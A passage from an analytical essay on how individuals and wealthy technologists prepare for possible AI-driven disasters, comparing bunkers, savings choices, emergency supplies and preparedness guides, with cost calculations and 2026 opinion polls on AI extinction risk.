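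None of this household advice treats AI as a separate reason to store supplies. The Swedish brochure opens with armed conflict, terrorism, cyberattacks and disinformation, some of which AI could make worse. National risk assessments and food research have begun to include AI. The British government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025 covers it among long-term pressures, which the report separates from sudden emergencies such as floods. In the United States, RAND's 2024 assessment of global catastrophic risk for the Department of Homeland Security covered AI alongside pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and severe climate change. *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) lists AI with war, volcanoes and pandemics as a possible cause of an unprecedented food shock.

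A household needs the same water whether a storm or an AI-assisted cyberattack has stopped the pumps, so advice for households need not mention AI. Governments do need to consider the cause, because it affects how many places lose service at once, how long repairs take and whether an attack might be repeated.

### Three days, two weeks or a year

The table compares three sizes of store for one adult who eats 2,200 kilocalories a day. The weights are for dry grain with 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram, and the amounts of water follow the American guidance. In the last row, the adult can still buy 60 per cent of their normal food and uses the store for the rest.

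| | 72-hour kit | Two-week store | A year's food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, as dry grain | 2 kg | 9 kg | 230 kg |
| Water for the same period | 11 litres | 53 litres | 1,380 litres |
| Power and water fail | Covers a short local failure | Covers a longer regional failure | Food lasts, but few homes can store the water |
| Pandemic | Saves a shopping trip or two | Covers a quarantine or a brief gap in deliveries | Allows months at home if water and power continue |
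| Harvest fails, food supply down 40% | Fills the gap for about a week | Fills the gap for five weeks | Fills the gap for two and a half years |

In an infrastructure failure, water usually runs out first. Someone who has stored a year's food but only three days' water will need a well, or a way to make river water safe to drink, from the fourth day. They will also need fuel to cook any grain they have stored.

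A pandemic is different because the taps may keep running. Two weeks of food lets a household isolate while someone is ill, or avoid the shops while deliveries are unreliable. A year's food could keep people who don't have to go out to work at home through several waves. If there were too few workers to keep the power stations running, the water supply would fail too, and water would again limit how long people could last.

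The smaller stores are of little use when a harvest fails, since the next one is usually months away. A year's food would help a great deal, but most people couldn't buy it after the harvest had failed. At 230 kilograms each, a year's grain for eight billion people comes to about 1.8 billion tonnes, more than half the world's annual grain harvest. Countries would have to build up such a reserve over several good years, and feeding people from public stocks would spare the poorest households from paying for their own.

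## Who is preparing for AI disasters, and how?

A few people say AI has led them to plan shelters or stop saving for retirement. Those found by reporters are mostly AI researchers, company founders, or people who know them. The more famous stories about technology billionaires' bunkers are weaker evidence, because many predate today's AI and some never had anything to do with it.

### Shelters and sanctuaries

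The journalist Rob Price interviewed several of these people for Business Insider in August 2025. Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?* summarises his article. It begins with "Henry", a pseudonym for an AI researcher who sees roughly a 50 per cent chance that AI will become advanced enough to threaten humanity within the next few years. Henry wants to build a shelter with high-efficiency air filters and three years of food, which for one adult would be almost 700 kilograms of dry grain. He worries about pathogens that someone might create with AI, or that an AI might create itself.

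Ulrik Horn has the same worry, and his startup, Fønix, sells shelters against pathogens for $39,000 each. It planned its first deliveries for 2026. Horn is particularly concerned about "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones, and he thinks AI will be able to create them within 5 to 10 years. He may well have started the company out of sincere fear, but his forecast also helps him sell shelters, and the price doesn't show how many people have bought one.

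James Norris, another entrepreneur, has built what he calls a "survival sanctuary" at an undisclosed location in Southeast Asia, and his business helps other people build similar ones. This is odd given his prediction that AI will lead to human extinction, since a sanctuary is only useful if somebody survives. Perhaps he is preparing for less extreme outcomes.

In *The Data Center Expert’s “Ride or Die” Plan for When AI Turns*, a Media and the Machine podcast interview, data centre expert Jennifer Elliott describes an off-grid bunker community that she is designing for a chosen group. She has started a list of members and is looking at two locations. She is one of the few named people who give AI as their reason for wanting a refuge.

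Of these four people, only Norris seems to have finished anything, and his secrecy makes the result hard to check. Henry and Elliott have plans, which cost much less than shelters and are easier to abandon.

### Pensions and careers

Other people have changed what they do with their money. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that he had stopped saving for retirement because he found it hard to imagine his money sitting in an account until he was 60. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article in The Atlantic (Wong, 2025), reports similar statements by the heads of two organisations concerned with AI risk. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doesn't pay into his retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, expects everything to be automated by the time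 he could use such savings, if people are still here.

Savings are useless if everyone is dead, and perhaps unnecessary if machines do all the work and everyone shares in the results. Haroon Choudery, who used to work on data at Facebook, draws the opposite conclusion from a similar forecast, that saving now matters more. He told Price that he had only a few years left to build wealth for himself and his children, because artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do practically all intellectual work at least as well as people) would then make work like his irrelevant.

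Not saving for retirement is also weak evidence of how strongly someone believes a forecast, because it leaves them more to spend today and they can start saving again next month. Researchers at leading AI companies tend to be well paid, and some own shares that could be worth more than an ordinary pension, so they may lose little security by not paying into one.

Price also spoke to the philosopher David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University, who has slightly increased his savings because of AI. Thorstad thinks that extreme views about AI spread in communities, especially in Silicon Valley, where clever people live and work together, read the same forums and listen to the same podcasts. This could explain why people in these communities find it normal when an acquaintance stops saving. The forecasts could still be right, because people who work on a technology may also be the first to notice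 what it can do.

An article like Price's can show that such people exist, but not how common they are. A reporter looking for people who have rearranged their lives will find some, and will have no reason to interview those who have the same fears but still save for retirement as usual. Some of the changes may also have other causes. Price presents Jason Liu as someone adapting to the age of AGI, but Liu took up ceramics and jiu-jitsu after a hand injury cut short his career as a software engineer.

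### What wealthy technologists have said and built

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, provides the best evidence of how a technology executive prepares, because he described his own preparations. In 2016 he said that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, water and gas masks. Harrison Dupré repeats this list in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*. According to Skinner (2025), who blogs about finance, Altman was preparing for a synthetic virus, an attack by AI or nuclear war. AI was therefore one of several reasons for his preparations six years before ChatGPT, but the list doesn't show what he owns today.

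Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has built an underground structure of about 5,000 square feet (460 square metres) on his estate in Hawaii, though none of the details reported here connect it to AI. He acknowledges it but disputes the word "bunker", calling it a little shelter and comparing it to a basement. According to Fortune (2024), Wired reported that the shelter would have its own energy and food supplies. The description "postapocalyptic bunker" came from anonymous workers who were guessing. Zuckerberg's team had hired separate crews for different parts of the site and forbidden them to speak to each other, so most of the workers probably knew little about the whole project.

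Even a very expensive shelter doesn't show that its owner expects to need it. Skinner puts the cost of Zuckerberg's Hawaiian estate at $270 million. Zuckerberg has more than $100 billion, so that is a smaller share of his wealth than $270 is for someone with $100,000. Many people would spend $270 to protect themselves from a danger they thought very unlikely.

A remark by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, is much more clearly about AI, but it comes second-hand from Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), who cite a book by the journalist Karen Hao. In 2023, Sutskever told colleagues that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI, and that going into it would be optional. He wanted to protect the company's key scientists from the conflict he expected when governments competed for the technology, rather than from a rogue AI. A researcher who was present told Hao that Sutskever belonged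 to a group who believed AGI would bring about "a rapture". It is hard to tell how literally he meant the plan, and Hao's account doesn't show that anyone built the bunker.

The most quoted claim, and the weakest, is LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's 2017 estimate that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some "apocalypse insurance". IMD's *What tech’s survivalist billionaires should be doing instead* gives an underground bunker as an example. But Hoffman was guessing about people he knew, and he added that the decision went along with buying a holiday home. A house in a pleasant, remote place could count as insurance even if it held no emergency supplies.

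Stories about New Zealand mostly date from the same period. Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, bought 477 acres there and became a citizen. Skinner quotes him as calling this a backup plan for a pandemic or global collapse, with no mention of AI. Skinner also reports that seven Silicon Valley entrepreneurs installed bunkers in New Zealand between 2015 and 2017. Even if both reports are right, they describe what a few rich people feared before today's AI systems existed.

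### The news of autumn 2026

Interest in the subject grew again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that earlier researchers had left with similar warnings, but that this time important staff still at the company publicly agreed that AI companies might be racing towards catastrophe. According to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*, Coxon left two months before he was due to receive his shares. Leaving at that financial cost is better evidence of sincere belief than stockpiling supplies. But resigning is not a way of preparing to survive a disaster, and his warning doesn't show that he or his former colleagues were building shelters.

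The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) claims in its headline that technology workers are buying bunkers, but the article only describes some Anthropic employees as scouting remote properties for private refuges. It names none of them and gives no source. Someone may well have looked at land, but the article isn't good evidence of a rush to buy bunkers.

The same article recounts an older episode, documented in court filings from 2023. Foundations linked to the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX had discussed buying Nauru, a Pacific island country, and building shelters there for a catastrophe that killed between 50 and 99.99 per cent of humanity, the same range as Rodriguez's three imaginary collapses. They never carried out the plan. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had also invested $500 million in Anthropic.

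On 27 November, the German magazine Der Spiegel published a cover story on the political power of technology billionaires, including Altman, Thiel, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Life.ru, a Russian outlet with state funding, covered the story in *Spiegel раскрыл, как «ИИ-князья» из Кремниевой долины готовятся к апокалипсису* (2026), which emphasises a smaller part of it, preparation for disaster. According to the article, members of the technology elite are building underground shelters and buying weapons, medicine and radiation protection, partly because of disasters their own technology might cause.

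Other summaries mostly repeat familiar examples. Ziua News' *Der Spiegel* (2026), a Romanian account, mentions Altman's supplies of 2016 and Zuckerberg's shelter, while UA.News' *Tech Billionaires Are Shaping a New World Order* mentions only the shelter. The Swedish Omni's *AI-miljardärer tycks vänta på jordens undergång* adds California Forever, a planned city that it attributes to the investor Marc Andreessen, although a city for 400,000 people is an unlikely hideout. Readers who first read these stories in November could easily have taken them for a response to the events of that summer and autumn.

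### The market in shelters

Shelter prices vary widely. The figures below come from Holistic News for Fønix, RTÉ for Fortitude Ranch, Fortune (2024) for Atlas, The Independent for the Survival Condo Project, and Fox News for Aerie.

| Seller | Price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fortitude Ranch | $2,000 to $20,000 to join, plus further fees | A place at a 50-acre site in West Virginia with bunkers, food and weapons |
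| Fønix | $39,000 | A shelter that protects against pathogens |
| Atlas Survival Shelters | $20,000 to several million, $500,000 on average | A private bunker, installed almost anywhere |
| Survival Condo Project | $3 million | A flat in a former missile silo in Kansas |
| Aerie | Up to $20 million | A luxury residence in a planned network of bunkers |

Of these, only Fønix has built its sales pitch around AI. Ron Hubbard, who runs Atlas, advertises his bunkers for disasters including tornadoes, volcanoes and nuclear fallout. His explanations for rising demand change with the news, and in 2024 he cited the war in Ukraine. According to posts reproduced in the Bulgarian Vesti.bg article *„Оцеляването на най-богатите“*, he reported ten times as many inquiries after the war with Iran began in 2026, and a jump in sales after that year's American midterm elections. He described himself as a Trump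 supporter and explained the jump by saying "we feel like we lost our country".

Hubbard said in 2024 that he sold at least one bunker on most days. If that means 250 a year at his average price, his annual revenue would be about $125 million, which only his accounts could confirm. Even at that rate, only about one American household in 500,000 would buy from him each year. Inquiries are even weaker evidence of demand, because asking for a price is free. Sellers also have an interest in giving the impression that other people are already buying.

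Bunker sales also leave out most of what people do to prepare. RTÉ notes that in a country with regular hurricanes, wildfires and floods, owning a generator and a stock of tinned food is common sense and needn't mean that the owner expects the world to end. Someone else might buy the same generator because of AI, and sales records wouldn't show the difference.

### Does a private exit weaken the will to prevent disaster?

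The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thinks that rich people who plan their escape are avoiding responsibility for the damage they do. He is describing a form of moral hazard, in which people take less care to prevent something because they are insured against it. A billionaire with a safe place to go may worry less about a disaster that would endanger everyone else.

Rushkoff's main evidence is a meeting he describes in Blätter's *Prepper mit Milliarden* (2025). He received about a third of his annual salary as a professor to speak at a luxury resort about the future of technology. His very wealthy listeners first asked about investments, then asked whether Alaska or New Zealand was the better place to go and how to build bunkers. Such people have shown little interest when he has suggested that they build ties with others and work for the common good. Rushkoff's *‘We will coup whoever we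 want!’* extends the criticism to grander schemes, such as Musk's city on Mars and Altman's wish to upload his mind to a computer.

Moral hazard can make an AI disaster more likely only if the person with the refuge has some influence over AI and believes the refuge would work. Henry may believe in his filters, but one researcher probably can't change much about how the industry behaves, whereas executives can. The objection is most serious for the disasters that private preparation handles best, such as an engineered pandemic or a war, which executives might survive in comfort while many other people died. They have less reason to feel safe from a superintelligence, against which bunkers are mostly useless.

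Many of these people also work on prevention. Soares and Hendrycks run organisations that try to reduce the risk from AI. Norris wants AI development to stop until its creators can show it is safe. Sutskever led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems and left in 2024 over how the company handled safety. In September 2026, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the United Nations Security Council to support an international coalition that would set safety standards.

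This is a good reply to the claim that people who prepare have given up on everyone else, but a weaker one to the claim about incentives, because someone can work on prevention and still accept more risk than they would without a refuge. Altman gives up little by making a speech compared with delaying a product. Testing whether refuges change behaviour would require comparing similar executives with and without one, or the same executives before and after they bought one. Rushkoff's meeting provides neither comparison, and his listeners were thinking of dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and revolts against the rich, rather than AI in particular.

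Rushkoff also has a practical objection that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He calls preparation a team sport, because starving neighbours will eventually break down the bunker's door. If he is right, bunkers protect their owners less than the owners think, and the owners have a selfish reason to care whether the people outside have enough to eat.

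## Which personal preparations are worth making?

Most people can't afford a private bunker, but many can afford a mask and two weeks of tinned food. Norman (2026), in *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, argues for a few cheap preparations like these and against doing much more. His argument about the "messy middle" has four steps:

1. If life mostly goes on as normal, there isn't much point in having prepared.
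2. If everyone dies, preparation is useless.
3. Between these extremes, things could go badly wrong in ways that a person's own preparations would still help with.
4. So people should choose preparations by how much they would help in those cases.

The point about extinction is hard to dispute, but Norman is too quick to dismiss the value of preparations when life goes on as normal. Stored water is useful after a water main bursts, and a good password also stops ordinary thieves.

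Norman favours preparations that are cheap, useful in many situations and don't depend on predicting exactly what will happen. He recommends three:

- A reusable respirator with suitable filters, for about £20 to £40.
- Better account security: a password manager, unique passwords, two-factor authentication, automatic updates and backups, at least one of them offline. Families should also agree on a way to check urgent requests for money, because AI will make impersonation more convincing.
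- Enough food, water, medicine and batteries for one or two weeks. People with plenty of space and money might store enough for a month or two, but he is less sure that the extra is worth it.

He would spend perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on all this, then go back to helping prevent disasters. More serious prepping strikes him as "more like an aesthetic than a calculated choice".

A respirator only works if it seals against the face, so the wearer should be clean-shaven, and members of a household will probably need different sizes. *Personal Pandemic Preparedness* (Ånestrand, 2025) describes a set that adds goggles, gloves and disinfectant to the respirator, for $120 to $180 a person. Ånestrand disclaims any expertise and wrote the guide after a day of research that included asking an AI model. The available respirators weren't designed mainly for hospitals or pandemics, according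 to *Elastomeric Respirators for COVID 19*, a medical article that calls for better ones and for stockpiles of them.

### Four guides compared

Norman recommends two longer guides alongside his own. *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (Todd, 2024) is mostly about money and position. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, advises people to save, get to know well-informed people, find a safe place outside the cities and build mental resilience. He also advises them to pursue goals sooner if those may become harder to reach later, such as a promotion or a move to another country.

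The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more cautious about changing anything. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), he argues that a normal life is worth living even for someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone. A normal future might still happen, and people who aren't ready for it will worry about it in the meantime. Living as though there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month, but not for years. It also becomes hard to admit a mistake once the consequences of having been wrong are too severe.

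Norman also discusses Levin (2026), in *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*. John-Clark Levin, who researches the path to superhuman AI, tells people to:

1. spend money on experiences now
2. avoid everyday dangers such as motorcycles
3. not rush into having children
4. keep offline copies of irreplaceable files
5. not treat medical conditions as permanent
6. not go overboard on environmentalism
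7. wean themselves off the quick rewards of social media
8. spend time with elderly relatives
9. assume that AI will one day recognise them in any public footage
10. build relationships
11. become better people.

Only the offline copies are a precaution against sudden disaster.

| | Norman | Todd | Mowshowitz | Levin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | Mostly agrees with Levin | Save a lot | Save most of what you would anyway | Under 40, usually spend now rather than after 2050 |
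| Debt | – | Long fixed-rate loans may pay off | Avoid it, except for a mortgage | Don't max out your credit cards |
| Children | Probably good to have them | – | Have them | Don't rush |
| Location | – | A safe place outside cities, and the right citizenship | Before buying a house, ask how hard it would be to undo | – |
| Supplies | One to two weeks | – | Nothing you shouldn't have had anyway | Offline backups |

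Much of this advice is good whether or not AGI arrives. Someone who spends more time with their grandparents loses little if Levin's forecasts are wrong. The advice on saving, moving and having children is riskier, because a mistake could be expensive or permanent.

### Should people still save?

Levin argues for spending for much the same reason that Soares and Hendrycks argue against saving for retirement, which is that the money will hardly matter if AGI either makes everyone rich or kills them. By this reasoning, a family that has been putting off a trip to Italy should go now.

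This leaves out the same middle outcomes that Norman's argument depends on. Someone might lose their job to AI in a country that shares none of the gains, or AGI might take much longer than Levin expects. He puts the chance of AGI before 2037 at more than 80 per cent, so a thirty-year-old still has an almost 20 per cent chance of reaching their forties in a fairly ordinary economy with no pension.

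Todd, like Haroon Choudery, draws the opposite conclusion because he expects wages to collapse. One of Levin's readers made the same point and added that it matters most outside the United States, since a country with no big AI companies to tax could afford only a small basic income. Levin recommends an emergency fund, but replied that most of his readers don't have time to save enough to live on for the rest of their lives. That is a weak reason not to save more, because savings to cover five years of expenses would still be very useful to someone who lost their job.

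*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* is often read as advice to get rich quickly, but it argues more broadly that if AI can replace workers, the owners of factories and data centres need other people less, and society has less reason to look after those people. A larger pension would do very little about the essay's main worry, which its author described in a later note as humanity's position as a whole, rather than who has more money than whom.

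*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a draft posted on the EA Forum, proposes that people estimate the chance that transformative AI will *not* arrive before they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise save. Someone who would normally save £500 a month and puts the chance at 40 per cent would save £200. The rule is easy to use but probably sets the figure too low. If transformative AI does not arrive in time, that person will retire on two fifths of the pension they would otherwise have had, and the first few thousand pounds of retirement income matter much more than the last few. The draft also suggests that the right amount may be somewhat higher, and makes an exception for people whose jobs AI may soon take.

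Mowshowitz's best argument for saving is that it is easy to reverse, whereas nobody can quickly make up for twenty years of missed contributions. An American can empty a retirement account in about a week for a 10 per cent penalty plus tax, and after enough years the tax advantages outweigh the penalty. The argument is weaker in Britain, where most people can't touch a private pension before their mid-fifties, so a British saver who takes Levin seriously might keep more in easy-access accounts.

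Spending can be urgent too, because a trip with an elderly parent may be impossible in five years. Mowshowitz allows for this and would bring a few important experiences forward. His position seems the most sensible of the three, since it does reasonably well whichever forecast is right. A normal future looks less likely now than when he was writing in 2023, but his advice doesn't depend on one being likely.

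The guides also disagree about borrowing and investing. Todd thinks long fixed-rate loans could pay off in an AI boom. Mowshowitz replies that a loan due in 2033 is free money only if the borrower never has to repay it, and that repayment might fall due just before the money would have been most useful. Either view is compatible with taking out a mortgage. A reader of the retirement draft hopes for thousandfold returns on AI shares. For that to happen, the market must have badly underestimated AI, the reader must pick the right companies, and shareholders must be able to keep the profits. Mowshowitz objects that investing in a company short of funds helps it build dangerous AI faster.

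### Is it worth moving?

Todd suggests getting citizenship in a country likely to control the wealth from AGI, such as the United States or a close ally, because its government might share that wealth with citizens. This may be right, but it depends on which country gets ahead, whether its government taxes the gains, and whether new citizens get a share. Such countries might also be more likely to be attacked in a war over AI. Someone who already wants to emigrate has a reason to apply soon, but few people should move abroad just for this.

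For a safe place outside the city, a calculation about nuclear war is a useful model. In March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with a good record, worked with others to estimate the risk of staying in London for another month. Their simplest version multiplies four chances:

0.00067 × 0.18 × 0.25 × 0.78 ≈ 0.000024

The forecasters multiplied the chances that NATO and Russia exchange nuclear weapons that month, that a weapon then hits London, that a well-informed person fails to leave in time, and that the explosion kills them. This gave a risk of death of 24 in a million, or an expected loss of about 10 hours for someone with 50 years left to live. The forecasters didn't recommend leaving. If a life is worth £2 million, avoiding the risk is worth £48, which wouldn't pay for many nights' accommodation elsewhere.

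Other reasonable people got very different answers. The individual forecasts ranged from under a minute lost to about two days, and a nuclear expert who reviewed the work gave an estimate roughly ten times higher. In its October update, Samotsvety (2022) guessed that readers would lose between 2 and 300 hours by staying for the next one to three months. Leaving would be silly if it saved 2 hours, but might well be sensible if it saved 300.

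The 0.25 in the formula is more useful than the total. It comes from assuming that three quarters of well-informed people would leave before an attack. If nobody left, the risk would be four times as high. So a Londoner could get much of the benefit of a house in the country by arranging to stay with a friend there and deciding in advance what would make them go. This wouldn't help in a disaster that came without warning. Moving permanently would, but it might mean giving up a job and the friends and neighbours whom both Todd and Levin consider important.

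### Should people delay having children?

Levin expects fertility medicine to improve so much in the 2030s that having a child in one's forties will be about as routine as having one in one's thirties is today. Women could then wait longer to have children and would feel less pressure to settle for the wrong partner.

If Levin is wrong, a woman who follows his advice may have no way to reverse her decision, unlike someone who has saved too much. A woman who is 33 now will be 44 in 2037, and by Levin's own figures there is nearly a one in five chance that AGI won't have arrived by then. Even if it has, doctors will need time to test new treatments and make them widely available. The advice not to marry the wrong person is sound, but it doesn't depend on AI.

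Mowshowitz thinks people should have children if they want them, even if the world may end. He would rather exist for a short time than never exist, and he thinks children give their parents hope and something to protect. Norman also disagrees with Levin about this, partly because of population ethics, though he wants to think more before having children himself. Their view depends on values that a forecast can't settle, so someone who thinks a short life is worth having may decide differently from someone who mainly fears that their child will suffer in a disaster.

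Levin discusses when to have children and Mowshowitz discusses whether to have them, so they disagree less than it seems. A couple who are ready now have little reason to wait for a medical breakthrough. Mowshowitz advises parents not to hide the risk from their children, but also not to tell them that they may not grow up, which would only upset them.

### What is a preparation worth?

A rough calculation can help with smaller purchases. The following figures are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that most people survive, that someone unprepared would have a 1 per cent risk of dying in it, and that preparation would cut this to 0.8 per cent. If a life is worth £2 million, the preparation is worth:

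0.05 × 0.002 × £2,000,000 = £200

A £40 mask that achieved the whole cut by itself would easily be worth buying, because it would break even at only a 1 per cent chance of disaster. A £300 kit that achieved the same cut would break even at 7.5 per cent.

The £2 million is close to the official British figure. The government valued preventing a death on the roads or railways at £1.14 million in 2000 prices, according to Hansard (2002), the record of debates in Parliament. The London Economic reports a later figure of about £1.8 million and an academic study that put the value at £8.59 million.

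In *You Should Get a Reusable Mask* (2025), Jeff Kaufman gets a much higher value from a similar calculation. He uses the death tolls of Covid and the 1918 flu to estimate a 0.02 per cent chance per year of dying in a pandemic, or 0.2 per cent over the ten years a mask should last. He assumes the mask would halve this risk. The American government values a life at $14 million, which makes the mask worth $14,000. Even if that figure is 100 times too high, the mask is worth $140, more than its price of $30 to $60. He leaves out AI to keep the estimate conservative.

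Kaufman's result is roughly fifty times the £200 above. About a factor of five comes from the higher value he puts on a life. The other factor of ten comes from the risk, because his starting risk of death is four times as high (0.2 per cent instead of 5 per cent of 1 per cent, or 0.05 per cent) and his mask removes half of it rather than a fifth.

Since the formula only multiplies, doubling any input doubles the result. The inputs differ in how wrong they might be:

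| Change to the illustrative figures | Preparation is worth |
|---|---|
| None | £200 |
| A life is worth £8.59 million | £859 |
| The chance of disaster is 1% | £40 |
| The chance of disaster is 20% | £800 |
| Preparation cuts the risk of death by 0.02 points instead of 0.2 | £20 |
| The disaster would kill 10% of unprepared people, and preparation halves this | £5,000 |

How much a preparation reduces the risk of death matters most, but this input has the least evidence behind it. *The Promotion of ‘Grab Bags’ as a Disaster Risk Reduction Strategy* (2018), a review of research on emergency bags, cites an American review that found a lack of evidence on whether the bags work and little research on how people choose the contents. Several studies simply treat owning a bag as a sign of being prepared. *Social support, educational, and behavioral modification interventions for improving household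 disaster preparedness* (2024), a review of 17 studies of programmes that try to improve preparedness, found no clear effect on whether people store supplies, which is a separate question from whether the supplies save lives.

The mask does nothing in a power cut, so if pandemics account for only 2 of the 5 percentage points, it is worth £80. If the mask provides most of the kit's reduction in risk, the other £260 spent on the kit has to be justified by the rest of that reduction.

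The calculation leaves out several benefits. A torch, warm bedding and a way to cook make a week without electricity much better, even for someone whose life was never in danger. One water filter or radio can serve a whole family, though each person needs their own mask. Storing food that the household will later eat takes up space but adds little expense. The same supplies also help in storms and floods, which are much more common than AI disasters. For many households, these benefits could be worth more than the reduced risk of death.

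It also leaves out time, which may be the largest cost. Spending 35 hours on Norman's plan, valued at £20 an hour, would come to £700, more than twice the price of the kit. If fewer deaths were the only benefit, the chance of disaster would have to be 25 per cent to justify the combined £1,000. So it makes sense to start with what takes an afternoon, such as ordering a mask, turning on two-factor authentication and buying some extra food, and to stop when the tasks become slow or expensive.

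The same effort could be well spent on everyday safety instead. The illustrative preparation cuts a person's risk of death by 1 in 10,000, and someone who often drives when tired could probably achieve more by stopping. *Singularity Survival Guide*, written for people who hope to live long enough to benefit from advanced AI, puts car accidents at the top of its list. Levin points out that accidents, suicide and homicide make up about 58 per cent of the risk of death for Americans aged 15 to 44. He adds that if AI leads to much longer lives, a young motorcyclist is risking far more than the usual 45 years of remaining life. This last point is speculative, but the case against drink-driving doesn't depend on it.

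### Can people prepare for what they can't foresee?

Nobody knows what an AI disaster would look like, so a household might store food for a famine and face a wave of fraud instead. Norman suggests choosing preparations that would be useful whatever the details. Water fits this advice better than a respirator, which is meant for one kind of disaster. But a respirator is cheap enough to be worth buying even if that disaster is unlikely.

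The objection is more serious for plans that depend on a particular future. A person who changes citizenship, buys AI shares or puts off having children needs the forecast to be roughly right about both what happens and when. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan* agrees that changing everything because of an uncertain prediction would be a terrible idea, but recommends writing a plan now, since a to-do list takes almost no effort. Mowshowitz similarly advises people to stay flexible. Such a plan might include which savings to use first after losing a job, or where to go if the city became dangerous.

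The probability of a disaster is as hard to foresee as the disaster itself, but a buyer doesn't need to know it exactly. With the illustrative figures, a £40 mask is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 1 per cent. The buyer still has to guess how much the mask would help. If it helped a tenth as much, the chance would have to be above 10 per cent.

### Would the time be better spent on prevention?

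Anyone who cares about other people and can contribute to prevention would almost certainly do more good that way than by preparing for their own survival. A disaster that killed 1 per cent of the world's eight billion people would cause 80 million deaths. Preparation that cuts one person's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 saves a ten-thousandth of a life on average. Prevention work would save as much by lowering the chance of that disaster by 1 in 800 billion. For someone who cares only about their own survival, preparation is the better choice, because the same prevention work would lower their own risk by only 1 in 80 trillion.

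Most people don't have to choose between preparing and working on AI safety, since they wouldn't otherwise spend the hour it takes to buy a mask on AI safety. Well-meant work can also do harm. Mowshowitz warns that people who go into AI to help usually end up making the systems more capable, and that those who exhaust or bankrupt themselves for the cause will be less able to help later. The objection is therefore strongest against elaborate preparations by people already doing useful work on prevention, which is why Norman sets a limit.

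Preparing early can also help other people. Kaufman notes that buying masks before a pandemic reduces the shortage when it starts. Someone who waits until then may take a mask that would otherwise have gone to a nurse.

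## How far do people act on what they expect?

In polls from autumn 2026, between 17 and 73 per cent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's survival, depending on the question. By November, shops were selling more emergency supplies, but computer failures and a rumour about a blackout seem to have caused much of the increase. Nobody has measured how many of the people worried about AI bought supplies. Economists have also looked at interest rates for a less direct sign of what people believe, because rates should rise if people stop saving in the expectation that they will be dead or very rich.

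### What people say they expect

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports the highest figure. Two weeks earlier, a poll for Politico asked 2,064 adults how great the risk was, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults to rate a list of risks from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

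| Poll | Answer | Share of American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos | A high risk of human extinction from AI | 33% |
| Politico | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

Most of the spread probably comes from the wording. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent could well be "very concerned", as most people would be about a 2 per cent chance that their plane will crash. News stories can also misstate the answers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two thirds of respondents warned of a "moderate" risk, but only 26 per cent chose that answer in the Politico poll, and another 37 per cent thought the risk was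 greater.

None of these answers includes a probability or a date, so it is hard to say what a respondent should do about them. For example, a person who expects AI to destroy humanity has little use for a pension if they expect it in 2030, but needs one as much as anyone if they expect it in 2130.

The answers also depend on politics. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026 the figure had risen to 61 per cent for liberals but had barely changed for conservatives, at 44 per cent. The technology was the same for both groups, so some of the difference probably reflects which politicians and media they trust. President Trump has called the warnings a hoax. But in a Politico poll, the same share of Republicans and Democrats, 17 per cent, said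 that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity.

Russians have such worries too. The Russian newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda reports an online poll of 1,800 adults in November 2026, in which 59 per cent thought fears of losing control of AI were definitely or probably justified. Russians over 60 were more likely to think so (68 per cent) than those under 30 (49 per cent).

Asking about extinction also doesn't show whether people should be storing water, because stored water only helps survivors. Americans seem to think survivable disasters are more likely. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI will hack secure computer systems, more than twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

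One older survey did ask about civilisational collapse. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks. Both groups rated existential risks, the class that included collapse, as much less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging. The voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than the experts did. The expert sample is weak because only 1.5 per cent of the 8,000 people emailed took part. The survey also predates the incidents and resignations of 2026, so it is better evidence of how people rank these risks than of how worried they are now.

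### What people do at home

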